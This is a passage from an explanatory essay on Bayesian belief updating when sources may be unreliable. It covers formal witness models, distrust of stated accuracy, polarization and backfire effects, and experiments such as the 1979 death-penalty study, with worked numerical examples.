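In the next section of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes considers why public debate so often fails to produce agreement. Suppose Mr A believes a controversial proposition and Mr B doubts it. Jaynes shows that probability theory doesn't guarantee that evidence for the proposition will move Mr B towards Mr A, or that evidence against it will move Mr A towards Mr B. Each man learns only that somebody has made a claim, and they may disagree about how far to trust that person.

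Jaynes thought scientists agree quickly because they trust each other, and that this trust was justified because a reported experiment turns out to be wrong only about once in a decade. That estimate now looks far too generous, as *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) cites projects that failed to replicate 64% of 100 psychology studies and 39% of 18 economics experiments. Jaynes also thought that in politics people expect deception from everyone, but he wasn't sure that this alone could keep them from agreeing.

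He also makes the stronger claim that hearing something has the opposite effect from the one the speaker intended if the listener thinks it more probable that she is being deceived than that the claim is true. This doesn't follow. In the table above, deception starts out far more probable than telepathy, yet the report still makes telepathy a thousand times as probable as before, even though the reader's trust in the researchers collapses. Her credence in telepathy would fall only if the report were less probable given telepathy than given no telepathy, and we can't establish that by comparing the priors of telepathy and deception.

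Even a habitual liar may be slightly more likely to make a claim when it is true, because true claims are easier to support and false ones risk exposure. Suppose a politician has a 0.95 probability of saying that crime fell if it did, and a 0.90 probability of saying so if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a listener whose credence in the claim was 0.30 should raise it to about 0.31.

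Anti-reliable sources, like the rival bidder at the car auction, are an exception. A report can also discredit earlier reports on the same subject. Suppose a reader gives telepathy some credence because of modest results from one laboratory. If the laboratory then announces a sensational result, she may conclude that it cheats, discount everything it has published, and believe in telepathy less than before.

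### Two models of a witness

Whether a report can lower belief in its own content depends on what one assumes an untrustworthy source does. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models that philosophers use for this. In both, the hearer revises her credence in the claim and her opinion of the source together. Both assume that the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are independent before the report. This is usually reasonable. For example, whether vaccines cause autism has no effect on the honesty of an acquaintance who says they do. An exception is a source who claims that people in general suffer from confirmation bias, because he is less likely to be reliable if the claim is true.

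Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first model in 2003. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which asserts the claim with some fixed probability *a* whether or not it is true. If the hearer starts with credence *h* in the claim and credence *r* that the source is reliable, then after the source asserts the claim:

likelihood ratio for the claim = 1 + r / ((1 − r) × a)

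new credence that the source is reliable = h × r / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

Ruth's mechanic was a source of this kind, with *h* = 0.3, *r* = 0.4 and *a* = 2/3.

The likelihood ratio is above 1 whenever *r* is above 0. So unless the hearer is certain that the source is a randomizer, its report should raise her credence in the claim at least slightly. Her trust in the source rises if *h* is greater than *a* and falls if it is smaller. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone saying that the Earth is flat. The hearer should find the claim slightly more probable than before and trust the speaker less. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, 2018) and Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested whether people revise their trust this way.

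Real witnesses don't make statements at random, but Merdes and colleagues defend the assumption that unreliable sources do. They treat it as a simple way to represent a hearer who has no idea how an unreliable source decides what to say, so its statements are uncorrelated with the truth as far as she can tell.

Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed the second model. Here a source's reliability is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that it tells the truth about the claim. A source at 1 is always right, a source at 0.5 is as good as a coin toss, and a source at 0 always asserts the opposite of the truth. The hearer spreads her credence over all these possibilities. If *M* is the average reliability she expects, then after a report:

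new credence in the claim = h × M / (h × M + (1 − h) × (1 − M))

A report now lowers credence in the claim whenever *M* is below 0.5. If Ruth's *M* for the mechanic were 0.4, his report of worn pads would lower her credence from 0.30 to 0.22.

In this model, a hearer who finds a claim improbable shifts her credence towards lower values of the source's reliability. If *M* starts just above 0.5, a few claims she finds incredible can push it below 0.5, and from then on she treats whatever the source asserts as evidence for the opposite. Merdes and colleagues find it problematic that the hearer's priors can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim.

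Part of this problem arises because the model, to keep large simulations manageable, stores the hearer's credence in the claim separately from her opinion of the source, and so does not record how the two depend on each other. Suppose she has credence 0.55 that a source's reliability is 0.8 and credence 0.45 that it is 0.2, so that *M* is 0.53. The source asserts a claim in which she has credence 0.10, then gives a second, independent report of the same claim.

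| | Credence with the shortcut | Credence with the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After one report | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| After two reports | 0.071 | 0.117 |

After the first report, *M* falls to 0.38, so with the shortcut the second report counts against the claim. The full calculation by Bayes' rule also uses the fact that the source is probably reliable if the claim is true, so the second report still counts in the claim's favour. If *M* had been below 0.5 from the start, Bayes' rule would have required the hearer to become less confident in the claim.

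The better model for a hearer depends partly on the people she deals with. Merdes and colleagues point out that if systematic liars are rare, ruling them out may make her beliefs more accurate on average, because she won't mistake honest people for liars. But then she could never discover a real one. They also conclude that neither model fully solves the problem facing a hearer who can't check the facts herself, which is that she has to use a source's claims to judge its reliability while using its reliability to judge those claims.

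### Different trust and mixed evidence

Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use Bovens and Hartmann's model to study belief polarization, in which two people's beliefs move further apart after they receive the same evidence. In their example, Alice and Bob are jurors in a murder trial. A police report says that a weapon like the one used in the murder was in the defendant's house, and a forensic report says that the DNA on the body isn't his. The model assumes that the jurors' initial trust in these sources doesn't depend on whether they think the defendant is guilty, which rules out confirmation bias in that initial trust.

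In this model, any one report moves both jurors' beliefs about the defendant's guilt in the same direction, but the police report can still polarize their trust in the police. If Bob thinks the defendant is probably guilty and Alice thinks he is probably innocent, the same report may raise Bob's trust and lower Alice's.

Reports from the police and the laboratory can together polarize Alice and Bob about guilt. Suppose Alice has credence 0.6 that the police are reliable and 0.4 that the laboratory is, while Bob's credences are the reverse. Suppose also that an unreliable source points to guilt with probability 0.4.

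| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in guilt before the reports | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood ratio of the police report | 4.75 | 2.67 |
| Likelihood ratio of the forensic report | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Both reports combined | 2.25 | 0.76 |
| Credence in guilt after the reports | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Alice and Bob would have moved apart even if they had agreed beforehand on the probability of guilt. If both had started at 0.50, Alice would have ended at 0.69 and Bob at 0.43. If they had swapped priors but kept their views of the sources, the same reports would have brought them closer together, with Alice rising from 0.25 to 0.43 and Bob falling from 0.75 to 0.70.

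Henderson and Gebharter calculate that at most a quarter of the possible combinations of trust lead to polarization on mixed evidence. If each juror trusts both sources equally, polarization can't happen. They therefore doubt that their model explains the best-known experiment on mixed evidence, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite conclusions. The participants had no reason to trust one study more than the other before reading them.

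The model fits public disputes better, since people often have a favourite newspaper or expert. It doesn't explain why people with the same opinions tend to trust the same sources, because it treats any such pattern as a coincidence. But its result for a single report suggests one way the pattern could arise. If each report a person finds plausible raises her trust in its source, and each implausible one lowers it, people with different opinions may gradually come to trust different sources.

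### Doubting how a source says it works

Sources often say how accurate they are. A fact-checking website might state that it rates 90% of true claims and only 10% of false claims as "true". Noor and Yang analyse a person who hears a description like this and doesn't entirely believe it.

They observe that someone who takes the description at face value has to satisfy a condition they call *homogeneity*. If a message becomes less common by the same factor whether the claim is true or false, her response to it shouldn't change, because the likelihood ratio stays the same. For example, if the website rated fewer claims and its two figures fell to 9% and 1%, a "true" rating would still have a likelihood ratio of 9.

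Someone with doubts may reasonably violate this condition. In Noor and Yang's example, a person gets a text from her sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling often texts, she will probably think the request is real. If the sibling nearly always phones, she may suspect a scam and refuse, even though the ratio of requests made in need to requests made without need is the same. Or she might take the unusual text as a sign of an emergency. Either way, she responds to how rare the message is as well as to the ratio.

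Noor and Yang list axioms that together are equivalent to Bayesian updating with complete trust, then remove homogeneity and keep the others. One of the remaining axioms is that messages a person didn't receive have no effect on how she responds to the one she did. Another is that a less informative message should leave her closer to her prior. They prove that anyone who satisfies the remaining axioms behaves as if she works out the probability of each message like this:

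probability of the message = τ × (stated probability) + (1 − τ) × (alternative probability)

The number τ (tau) is her trust in the source's description of itself. The alternative is her own theory of what produces the messages if that description is wrong. She applies Bayes' rule to the mixture of the two, so distrust adds a hypothesis to her model of the source without requiring a different rule for updating.

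This result is useful because it limits what distrust can explain. Other theorists have asked whether a person's beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule under some assumptions about her evidence, and they nearly always are. Noor and Yang cite a proof that, roughly, her beliefs are consistent whenever her prior is a weighted average of her possible posteriors. We therefore learn very little from calling someone a Bayesian with unusual assumptions unless something restricts those assumptions. Noor and Yang's model restricts them by requiring a single level of trust and a single alternative to account for her responses to many different descriptions of the source.

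Suppose one reader doubts a claim and another believes it. Both think there is a 0.6 probability that the fact-checking website's description of itself is correct, and that otherwise the site rates claims by tossing a coin. The site then rates the claim "true". For both readers, the probability of this rating is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 if the claim is true and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2.85, well below the 9 that the site's own figures imply.

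| | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the claim before the rating | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Credence after, if she trusted the site completely | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Credence after, with trust 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Trust in the site's description after | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The doubter trusts the site less because its rating surprised her. She expected a "true" rating with probability 0.18 if the site's description was accurate and 0.5 if the site was flipping a coin, so the rating is evidence for the coin. The believer expected a "true" rating with probability 0.82 if the description was accurate, so for her the same rating is evidence against the coin. The two readers started with the same opinion of the site and used the same likelihood ratio for the claim, but they now disagree about whether the site can be trusted.

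If the site's stated figures were 0.09 and 0.01, and the doubter started with the same trust and alternative, a "true" rating would raise her credence only to 0.12 and lower her trust to 0.05.

### Conservatism and confirmatory updating

Both readers changed their minds less than the site's stated accuracy would justify. Psychologists call this *conservatism* and have often observed it in experiments. Noor and Yang show that it always occurs when the alternative is uninformative, like a coin toss. In that case, the rarer a message was supposed to be, the less the person responds to it. Noor and Yang cite an experiment published in 2026 in which people on average responded this way. They find no alternative that makes people overreact to surprising messages from every possible source, although some can produce overreaction in particular cases.

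Their model also produces a kind of confirmation bias. Suppose the site is as accurate as it says, and the believer looks up many claims that she gives a credence of 0.90, of which nine in ten are true. The site will rate 82% of them "true", raising her credence to 0.96 each time, and 18% "false", lowering it to 0.76 each time. Her credence afterward averages about 0.93, so her confidence tends to grow beyond what the facts justify. Similarly, claims that the doubter gives a credence of 0.10, of which one in ten is true, end up at 0.07 on average. Noor and Yang call this *confirmatory updating*.

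The believer wouldn't notice anything wrong. Given her doubts about the site, she expects it to rate only 69% of these claims "true", so her expected credence after seeing a rating is exactly 0.90. Her beliefs satisfy the martingale property under her own probabilities but not under the real frequencies. A researcher who told participants how accurate a source was, and assumed they accepted that figure, could easily mistake the discrepancy for a failure to follow Bayes' rule.

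The direction of the drift depends on what the person suspects. These readers suspect the site is less accurate than advertised, so their strong opinions get stronger. If they suspected it was more accurate than advertised, their strong opinions would become more moderate on average. Noor and Yang also describe a student who underestimates how lenient his adviser is. He hears praise more often than he expects and, on average, comes to think too highly of his research. The level of trust affects how large these biases are, but not which of them occurs.

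Confirmatory updating differs from polarization because whenever the site rates a claim, the doubter and the believer both shift their belief in that claim in the same direction. Over many claims, both may still become overconfident.

Mixed evidence doesn't move their opinions further apart either, if they share the coin-toss alternative. If one rating is "true" and another is "false", the likelihood ratios are 2.85 and 1/2.85, which cancel out. Noor and Yang show that mixed evidence can strengthen opposite opinions only if people with different priors also have different alternatives.

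Suppose the believer suspects that when the site departs from its stated method, it always rates the claim "false", and the doubter suspects that it always rates it "true". The believer gives a "true" rating its full likelihood ratio of 9, since she thinks a site departing from its method wouldn't have produced it, but she discounts a "false" rating, so that its ratio is about 0.49 instead of 0.11. One rating of each kind gives a combined ratio of 4.4, which raises her credence from 0.90 to 0.98. The doubter discounts the "true" rating instead, and her credence falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

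This example assumes that each rating has a separate chance of departing from the stated method. If the site either always followed its method or always gave a "false" rating, a single "true" rating would prove to the believer that it follows the method, and the mixed ratings would cancel out again. She can remain suspicious of the "false" rating only if she thinks the bias affects only some ratings.

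### When a report may backfire

A *backfire effect* occurs when evidence against a claim makes someone more confident in it, or evidence for a claim makes her less confident. Noor and Yang's model permits this, but an uninformative alternative can't produce it. The person has to suspect that the source tends to say the opposite of the truth, and to suspect it strongly enough to outweigh her trust. In their model, a message that is supposed to support a claim lowers her credence when

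(1 − τ) × (A₀ − A₁) > τ × (S₁ − S₀)

S₁ and S₀ are the stated probabilities of the message if the claim is true and if it is false, and A₁ and A₀ are the same probabilities under her alternative. For the fact-checking site, S₁ − S₀ is 0.8. The table shows how low her trust in the site's description must be for a "true" rating to make her doubt the claim more.

| Alternative probability of a "true" rating if the claim is true | If the claim is false | A "true" rating backfires if trust is below |
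|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never backfires |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.56 |

When trust in the source is 0.6, a "true" rating can't lower credence in the claim under any alternative. When trust is 0.4 and the alternative is the one in the third row, the rating lowers a credence of 0.10 to about 0.07.

A reader who responds this way must also believe the claim more after a "false" rating, with her credence rising from 0.10 to 0.13. This makes it possible to test whether a backfire effect reflects distrust of this kind. If someone becomes surer that a claim is false whether the site rates it "true" or "false", then suspecting the site of reversing the truth can't explain her beliefs. Her updates also violate the martingale property if she knew that one of the two ratings was coming.

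A report can also move two people's beliefs in opposite directions when neither of them distrusts its source. Henderson and Gebharter describe an example by Jern, Chang and Kemp in which two doctors see the same positive test for a disease. If the patient's blood sugar is high, a positive result is more probable with the disease (0.9) than without it (0.3). If his blood sugar is low, a positive result is less probable with the disease (0.1) than without it (0.8). Alice has credence 0.8 that the patient has the disease and 0.8 that his blood sugar is high, and the result raises her credence in the disease to 0.88. Bob has credence 0.2 in each, and the same result lowers his credence in the disease to 0.08. They agree about how the test works, and would agree much more about what the result shows if someone measured the patient's blood sugar.

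### Changing trust to suit the message

In Noor and Yang's model, trust changes after every message, as it did for the doubter and the believer. But a person has to start from the same trust and the same alternative whichever method the source says it used.

They support this with a betting argument. Suppose a garage tosses a coin to decide which of two gauges to use, then reports that a driver's brake pads are worn. If the driver knew which gauge the garage had used, her credence that the pads were worn would be 0.60, whichever gauge it was. Because she doesn't know which, she trusts the report less and her credence is 0.40. A bookmaker can buy from her, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the pads are worn. He then tells her which gauge the garage used and sells the ticket back to her for 55 cents. She loses 10 cents whichever gauge it was and whether or not the pads are worn.

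She can still believe some of a source's messages more readily than others. If she suspects that a garage invents faults, her alternative is that it reports worn pads whatever their condition. She can then doubt a report that the pads are worn but fully trust a report that they are fine, because a garage that always invents faults would never report that.

The rule seems too strict in one respect, since what a source says about its own accuracy can be a reason to trust it less. Jaynes and Bretthorst would have been believed more easily if they had claimed a smaller improvement. Noor and Yang note that a person might treat a source's description of its accuracy as evidence about the source, so her trust would depend on what it claimed. Their theorem applies only to a range of descriptions that she finds equally credible, so it covers a fact-checking site that might say it is 85% or 90% accurate,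 but perhaps not one that says it is never wrong.

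## Laboratory experiments on learning which sources to trust

Nobody can calculate exactly what Ruth should believe after her mechanic reports a fault, because nobody knows exactly how often he invents them. In a laboratory, researchers can create a source whose accuracy they know, or ask people to state the probabilities they are using, and then work out what Bayes' rule requires. Most of these experiments use invented sources and topics that participants have no stake in, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for wrong answers.

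### Surprising claims and untrustworthy speakers

Collins and colleagues ran five experiments on whether people judge a claim by its source and a source by its claims, as both of the witness models require. In the first, 99 people rated from 0 to 10 how convincing they found various claims, such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. They then imagined hearing the same claim from a man called Michael, described to some as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict, and rated it again. In the second experiment, 131 people rated Michael's reliability before and after learning what he had said, either the claim about valium or the more ordinary advice to drink plenty of fluids. The researchers then repeated both experiments with 79 new people in each.

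| Average change on the 0–10 scale | First version | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after a reliable source asserts it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, after an unreliable source asserts it | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Source's reliability, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Source's reliability, after a surprising claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The evidence that surprising claims lower trust is weaker than the rest, because the last figure in the table is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The fifth experiment, with 416 people, gives some support for this effect. Participants read that Michael had told someone about valium or about fluids, and that he later said a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. They rated only the claim about the new medicine, not Michael himself. Across several such stories, people rated the second claim 0.64 points lower when the first had been surprising than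 when it had been expected. Participants who read no first claim gave ratings close to those of people who read an expected one, which suggests that most of the difference came from the surprising claims.

Participants' ratings of a claim fell after an unreliable source asserted it, and Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable. That may go too far, because participants rated how convincing the claim was, not how probable it was. Someone might find the advice to drink fluids less convincing when it comes from a drug addict and still think fluids just as likely to help. The ratings also can't be compared with a calculated posterior, so these experiments can test whether beliefs move in the right direction but not whether they move by the right amount.

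### Helpful, random, lying and slanted sources

In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which the correct answer can be calculated. Participants played citizens of an alien planet who had to decide whether a blue or a green policy was better. In each round, what was effectively a coin toss determined the better policy. Five experts at a news station each endorsed one policy. Participants then stated how confident they were in blue or green, and were rewarded for accuracy.

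Participants met four stations for 28 rounds each. The researchers warned them that stations might be uninformative or biased, but didn't describe the four types:

- At the helpful station, each expert endorsed the better policy 75% of the time.
- At the random station, each expert did so 50% of the time.
- At the opposite station, each expert did so only 25% of the time.
- At the blue-biased station, each expert endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better.

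The table shows how confident someone should be that blue is better if she knows which type of station she is dealing with.

| Experts endorsing blue | Helpful | Random | Opposite | Blue-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.50 | under 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The opposite station is anti-reliable, but anyone who has worked this out can learn as much from it as from the helpful station. The biased station is harder to interpret. Because four or five of its experts usually say blue is better when it is, a majority of only three to two for blue is evidence for green.

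In the first version of the game, 123 American adults found out after every round which policy was better. By the end they believed the helpful station, mostly ignored the random one and believed the reverse of what the opposite one told them. Their judgments about the opposite station started no better than chance but became almost as accurate as those about the helpful one. They did much worse with the biased station. When three of its experts endorsed blue, participants' confidence in blue averaged close to 50%, although the correct figure was 19%. Most showed no clear sign of noticing the slant.

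In the second version, 111 people never learned the truth. Instead, they saw the verdicts of a second panel of five experts, and the researchers told them that each of these experts was right 75% of the time. A majority of such a panel is right about nine times in ten. Even so, participants believed the opposite station often enough to do worse than chance in the first half of the rounds, and they only reached chance in the second half. As a group, they showed no reliable sign of detecting the biased station's bias. An ideal Bayesian learner does nearly as well in this version as in the first, so the second panel gave participants enough information, but they failed to use it.

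Part of the difficulty was that participants started out trusting. Schulz and colleagues estimated from participants' choices that they initially expected a station's experts to be right about 60% of the time in the first version and 68% in the second. This is a sensible hyperprior for someone who mostly meets honest sources, but it leads to mistakes when the source is a liar. In the first version, where the researchers could measure this, participants learned that a station was helpful about as quickly as they learned that one was unhelpful, contrary to the common saying that trust is hard to win and easy to lose.

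After each station, participants also rated how much they trusted it and how much it improved their decisions. They trusted the opposite station least, but some said it had helped them a great deal. Trust ratings alone would not have shown that these participants were using the station's information.

The Bayesian model that closely followed participants' learning had nine adjustable settings for things like forgetting and initial trust. Its good fit is evidence that people learned in a broadly Bayesian way, but not that they learned as well as they could have. A version with no adjustable settings and no initial trust outperformed the participants with both kinds of feedback.

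### Feedback from known liars

Participants in that game had to discover how honest each source was, but Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, gave participants this information. In the main study, 204 people chose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines. One machine in each pair paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, but players had to work out which was which. They never saw whether they had won. Instead, a computerized agent reported the result, and a star rating showed how often that agent told the truth. The researchers quizzed players on the ratings beforehand and paid a bonus of up to £2 based on their actual winnings.

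If an agent always tells the truth, a reported win is three times as likely from the better machine as from the worse one. If the agent lies a quarter of the time, the probability of a reported win is 0.625 for the better machine and 0.375 for the worse one, a ratio of 1.67. If it lies half the time, both probabilities are 0.5 and the player should ignore the report.

| Agent | Tells the truth | Likelihood ratio of a reported win | Measured effect of feedback on repeating a choice |
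|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars | 100% | 3 | 1.41 |
| Two stars | 75% | 1.67 | 0.49 |
| One star | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

The last column comes from the researchers' statistical model, where zero means players ignored the feedback. Players responded more strongly to agents that were more honest, as Bayes' rule requires. But they also responded to the one-star agent, whose feedback was worthless. They were about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after this agent reported a win than after it reported a loss, which made their choices less accurate.

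An earlier study by the same researchers, with 104 people, found no sign that players learned from an agent that lied half the time. Players in the main study dealt with three pairs of machines at a time instead of one, so the heavier demands on memory may explain the difference. The instructions may also have contributed, because players knew that the agent lied half the time but weren't told that its reports were therefore no more informative than coin tosses. Some may not have worked this out.

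Other evidence suggests that people find it hard to ignore worthless signals. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes an experiment that used each participant's last stated belief as the prior for the next update. Participants revised their beliefs even after signals that carried no information, and did so more often when the signals came as part of a story. When the signals were informative, adding a story made no clear difference to how often participants revised their beliefs.

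A Bayesian could respond to the one-star agent if she didn't fully believe its star rating. Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested this by comparing Bayesian models with a more flexible model that lets each agent's feedback have any amount of influence. When the Bayesian model treated the star ratings as accurate, the flexible model fit 71% of players better. When the Bayesian model let each player have their own opinion of the two lying agents, the flexible model fit only 54% better, which is not reliably different from half. Players' private doubts about the ratings could therefore account for much of their apparent error.

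Doubts about the agents' honesty ratings can't explain why players learned more from the honest agent than either Bayesian model predicted, since doubting its rating would have made them learn less. Its feedback also had more influence when the previous feedback on the same pair had come from a less honest agent, as if the truth stood out better after a possible lie. The Bayesian models assumed that players began each pair with no idea how often machines pay out, but players had already completed 45 practice rounds with honest feedback and the same odds. Anyone who had noticed that each pair contained a good machine and a bad one had reason to learn faster. That would apply to all the agents, though, and wouldn't explain why their order mattered.

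Players also learned more from reports of wins than from reports of losses. They learned from both when the agent was honest. When the agents lied, players learned from reports of wins, but there was no clear evidence that they learned from reports of losses. The gap between wins and losses was about the same size for all three agents, but it made up a larger share of what players learned from the liars. Both Bayesian models predicted that players would learn more from losses.

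Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that a source of doubtful honesty lets people accept good news and dismiss bad news as a lie. A simpler explanation may be that players tend to repeat their last choice whatever they hear, which looks much like learning only from wins. When the researchers simulated players with this habit and no preference for good news, they got a similar pattern, but it differed less between honest and lying agents than in the real data. Players therefore probably do have some preference for good news, even in a game with little money at stake.

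### Rare messages and doubts about stated odds

If people privately doubt what researchers tell them about a source, that doubt should have other observable effects. Noor and Yang cite two experiments from 2026 that look for such effects. In *Decomposing belief updating*, Tashfeen Saeed kept the prior and the likelihood ratio fixed but made the message rarer under each hypothesis. On average, people updated less when the message was rarer, which violates the homogeneity condition that complete trust requires.

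Distrust of the stated process could explain this, but so could poor arithmetic. Even someone who fully trusted the source would treat 8% against 4% as weaker evidence than 80% against 40% if she subtracted the probabilities instead of dividing them.

In *Confidence in Inference*, Hu tested whether people are certain of the process that produces signals, using the beliefs they formed after signal sequences of different lengths. To see why length matters, suppose one person is certain that a source is right 65% of the time, while another thinks it is equally likely to be right 80% or 50% of the time. Both begin with credence 0.50 in a claim, and the source then gives several separate reports that the claim is true.

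| Reports supporting the claim | Credence if certain the source is 65% accurate | Credence if unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

After one report, the two people are equally confident. After several, the unsure person is less confident than the other, because all the reports might be coming from the same coin. Hu found that 95% of participants behaved as though they had some doubt about the process described to them.

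Researchers can therefore seldom assume that participants fully believe the stated odds. But the 95% figure doesn't measure how strongly participants doubt those odds, and someone who fully believed them could also fail a test of complete confidence by combining the signals badly.

### Witnesses who think alike

A listener with several sources has to consider whether the sources reached their conclusions separately. Suppose three commentators say that a politician is guilty, and each is right 80% of the time. If they investigated separately, their combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises a credence of 0.50 to 0.98. If they repeat one newspaper that is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the credence rises to 0.80.

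Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, tested whether people consider how independent sources are of one another when judging their testimony. They gave 351 British participants four short reports about politicians accused of misconduct such as tax evasion or bullying staff. In each report, three commentators thought the politician was guilty and three thought he was innocent. The members of one group of three had similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, while the members of the other group differed from one another in all these respects. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 before the testimony and again after each group's testimony.

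On average, the more diverse group moved participants' ratings 9.3 points towards its view, and the more uniform group moved them 3.9 points. The overall effect of the same six verdicts therefore depended on which group was more diverse. The rating of guilt rose by 2.9 points when the commentators who said "guilty" were the more diverse group, and fell by 8.0 points when those who said "innocent" were.

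The experiment shows that people could split into two camps with diverging beliefs if they disagreed about which group was more independent. It didn't produce such a split itself, because the same participants saw both arrangements. Young and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation of why people might disagree about independence. In their model, a group that agrees on an implausible claim looks more dependent than a group that agrees on a plausible one, because members who share a bad source tend to make the same mistake. Supporters of rival parties could therefore each come to believe that the other side's members are repeating one story instead of judging independently. The researchers haven't yet tested whether real partisans see each other this way.

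The experiment made independence unusually easy to notice because participants were told explicitly how similar the commentators were. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper gave mixed results, and in two of them people mostly made no allowance for sources that had copied one another. The description of the uniform group may also have suggested partisanship as well as dependence, since its three commentators shared an ideology. A participant could distrust each of them as partisan without considering whether they had influenced one another. Participants also did not learn how accurate the commentators were, so the shifts of three and eight points cannot be compared with an exact Bayesian figure.

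### Benchmarks from people's own probabilities

Researchers can calculate an exact Bayesian figure without fixing a source's accuracy if they ask each participant how accurate she assumes it is. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado did this with 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans in the United States in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*. Participants read about a fictional politician, Henry Light, who was described as a Democrat, as a Republican or without a party. A prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and later a second prosecutor said no bribery had occurred.

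At each stage, participants estimated how probable it was that Light took the bribe and how reliable the prosecutor was. They also estimated how likely a reliable prosecutor and an unreliable one would each be to report bribery, both if the bribe had happened and if it had not. The researchers put these answers into Bovens and Hartmann's model to calculate what each participant should have concluded given her own estimates.

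The accusation raised participants' average estimate of the probability of bribery by 7 to 9 points out of 100, less than the model predicted from their own assumptions. After the second prosecutor's denial, their beliefs returned to about where they had started, with no clear difference from the model's predictions. Party loyalty affected how guilty participants thought Light was throughout, but not how much they changed their minds. The model predicted individuals' beliefs only approximately, with a correlation of 0.51 between predicted and actual beliefs.

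Trust in the first prosecutor fell by 18 points among participants who shared Light's party and by 10 among those who supported the other party. Sanna and colleagues think the larger drop could be an attempt to discredit someone who attacked the participants' own side, but they also note that the accusation was more surprising to people who had thought Light was honest. Trust also fell by 18 points among participants who did not know Light's party and so had no side to defend, which supports the second explanation.

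A benchmark of this kind can only test consistency, so someone with absurd views about prosecutors would pass if she applied them correctly. Answering detailed questions about hypothetical prosecutors may also have led participants to reason more carefully.

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone receives information shouldn't affect her final beliefs, whatever probabilities she starts with. Learning who made a claim should therefore matter as much after hearing the claim as before. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read a news story about the closure of a waterworks, in which one source suggested a cause and another retracted it. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The more credible sources had more influence on readers' later judgments when readers knew about the source before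 reading what it said, but credibility had no effect when they found out afterwards, even though they still learned it before making those judgments. Someone who learns only after reading a story that it came from an unreliable blog may therefore go on believing it as firmly as if a credible journalist had written it.

### Competence without much at stake

In these experiments, most people gave more weight to better sources, and many learned to reverse what a consistent liar told them. They made their clearest errors when sources were slanted, signals were worthless or feedback was indirect. Those conditions are common outside the laboratory. Ruth, for example, may never find out whether her brake pads were worn, and any second opinion she gets will come from another garage that sells brake pads.

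Schulz and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted other people and the media. The answers had no detectable relation to how well they played the game, although the samples were too small to rule out a weak one. Someone can apparently be good at spotting a lying news station in the game and still choose her news at home for different reasons. The game excluded such reasons by design, since no participant had cause to hope that the blue policy was better. Ines might do well at it and still disbelieve the mechanic, because nothing in the game would make her lose a holiday.

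## Experiments that give opposed groups the same evidence

In an experiment published in 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies to read. Both groups said afterwards that they had become surer of their original views. Scholars have since cited the result hundreds of times, often as proof that people interpret evidence to fit their opinions. Other researchers repeated the experiment and got the same self-reports, but when they measured people's beliefs before and after the reading, the two groups seldom moved further apart.

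### The death-penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent opinions on the death penalty. Half supported it and thought it deterred crime, and half opposed it and thought it didn't. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. The studies used different methods: one compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result across students, so a preference for one method couldn't explain a preference for one result. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, call such evidence "matched", meaning that it differs as little as possible except in the side it favours.

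Students first saw only a study's result and rated how much it had changed their minds. They then read about its methods and criticisms of them, rated its quality, and again rated how much their views had changed. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
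| How convincing the first study was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the second study was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence, after both | +1.4 | −1.8 |

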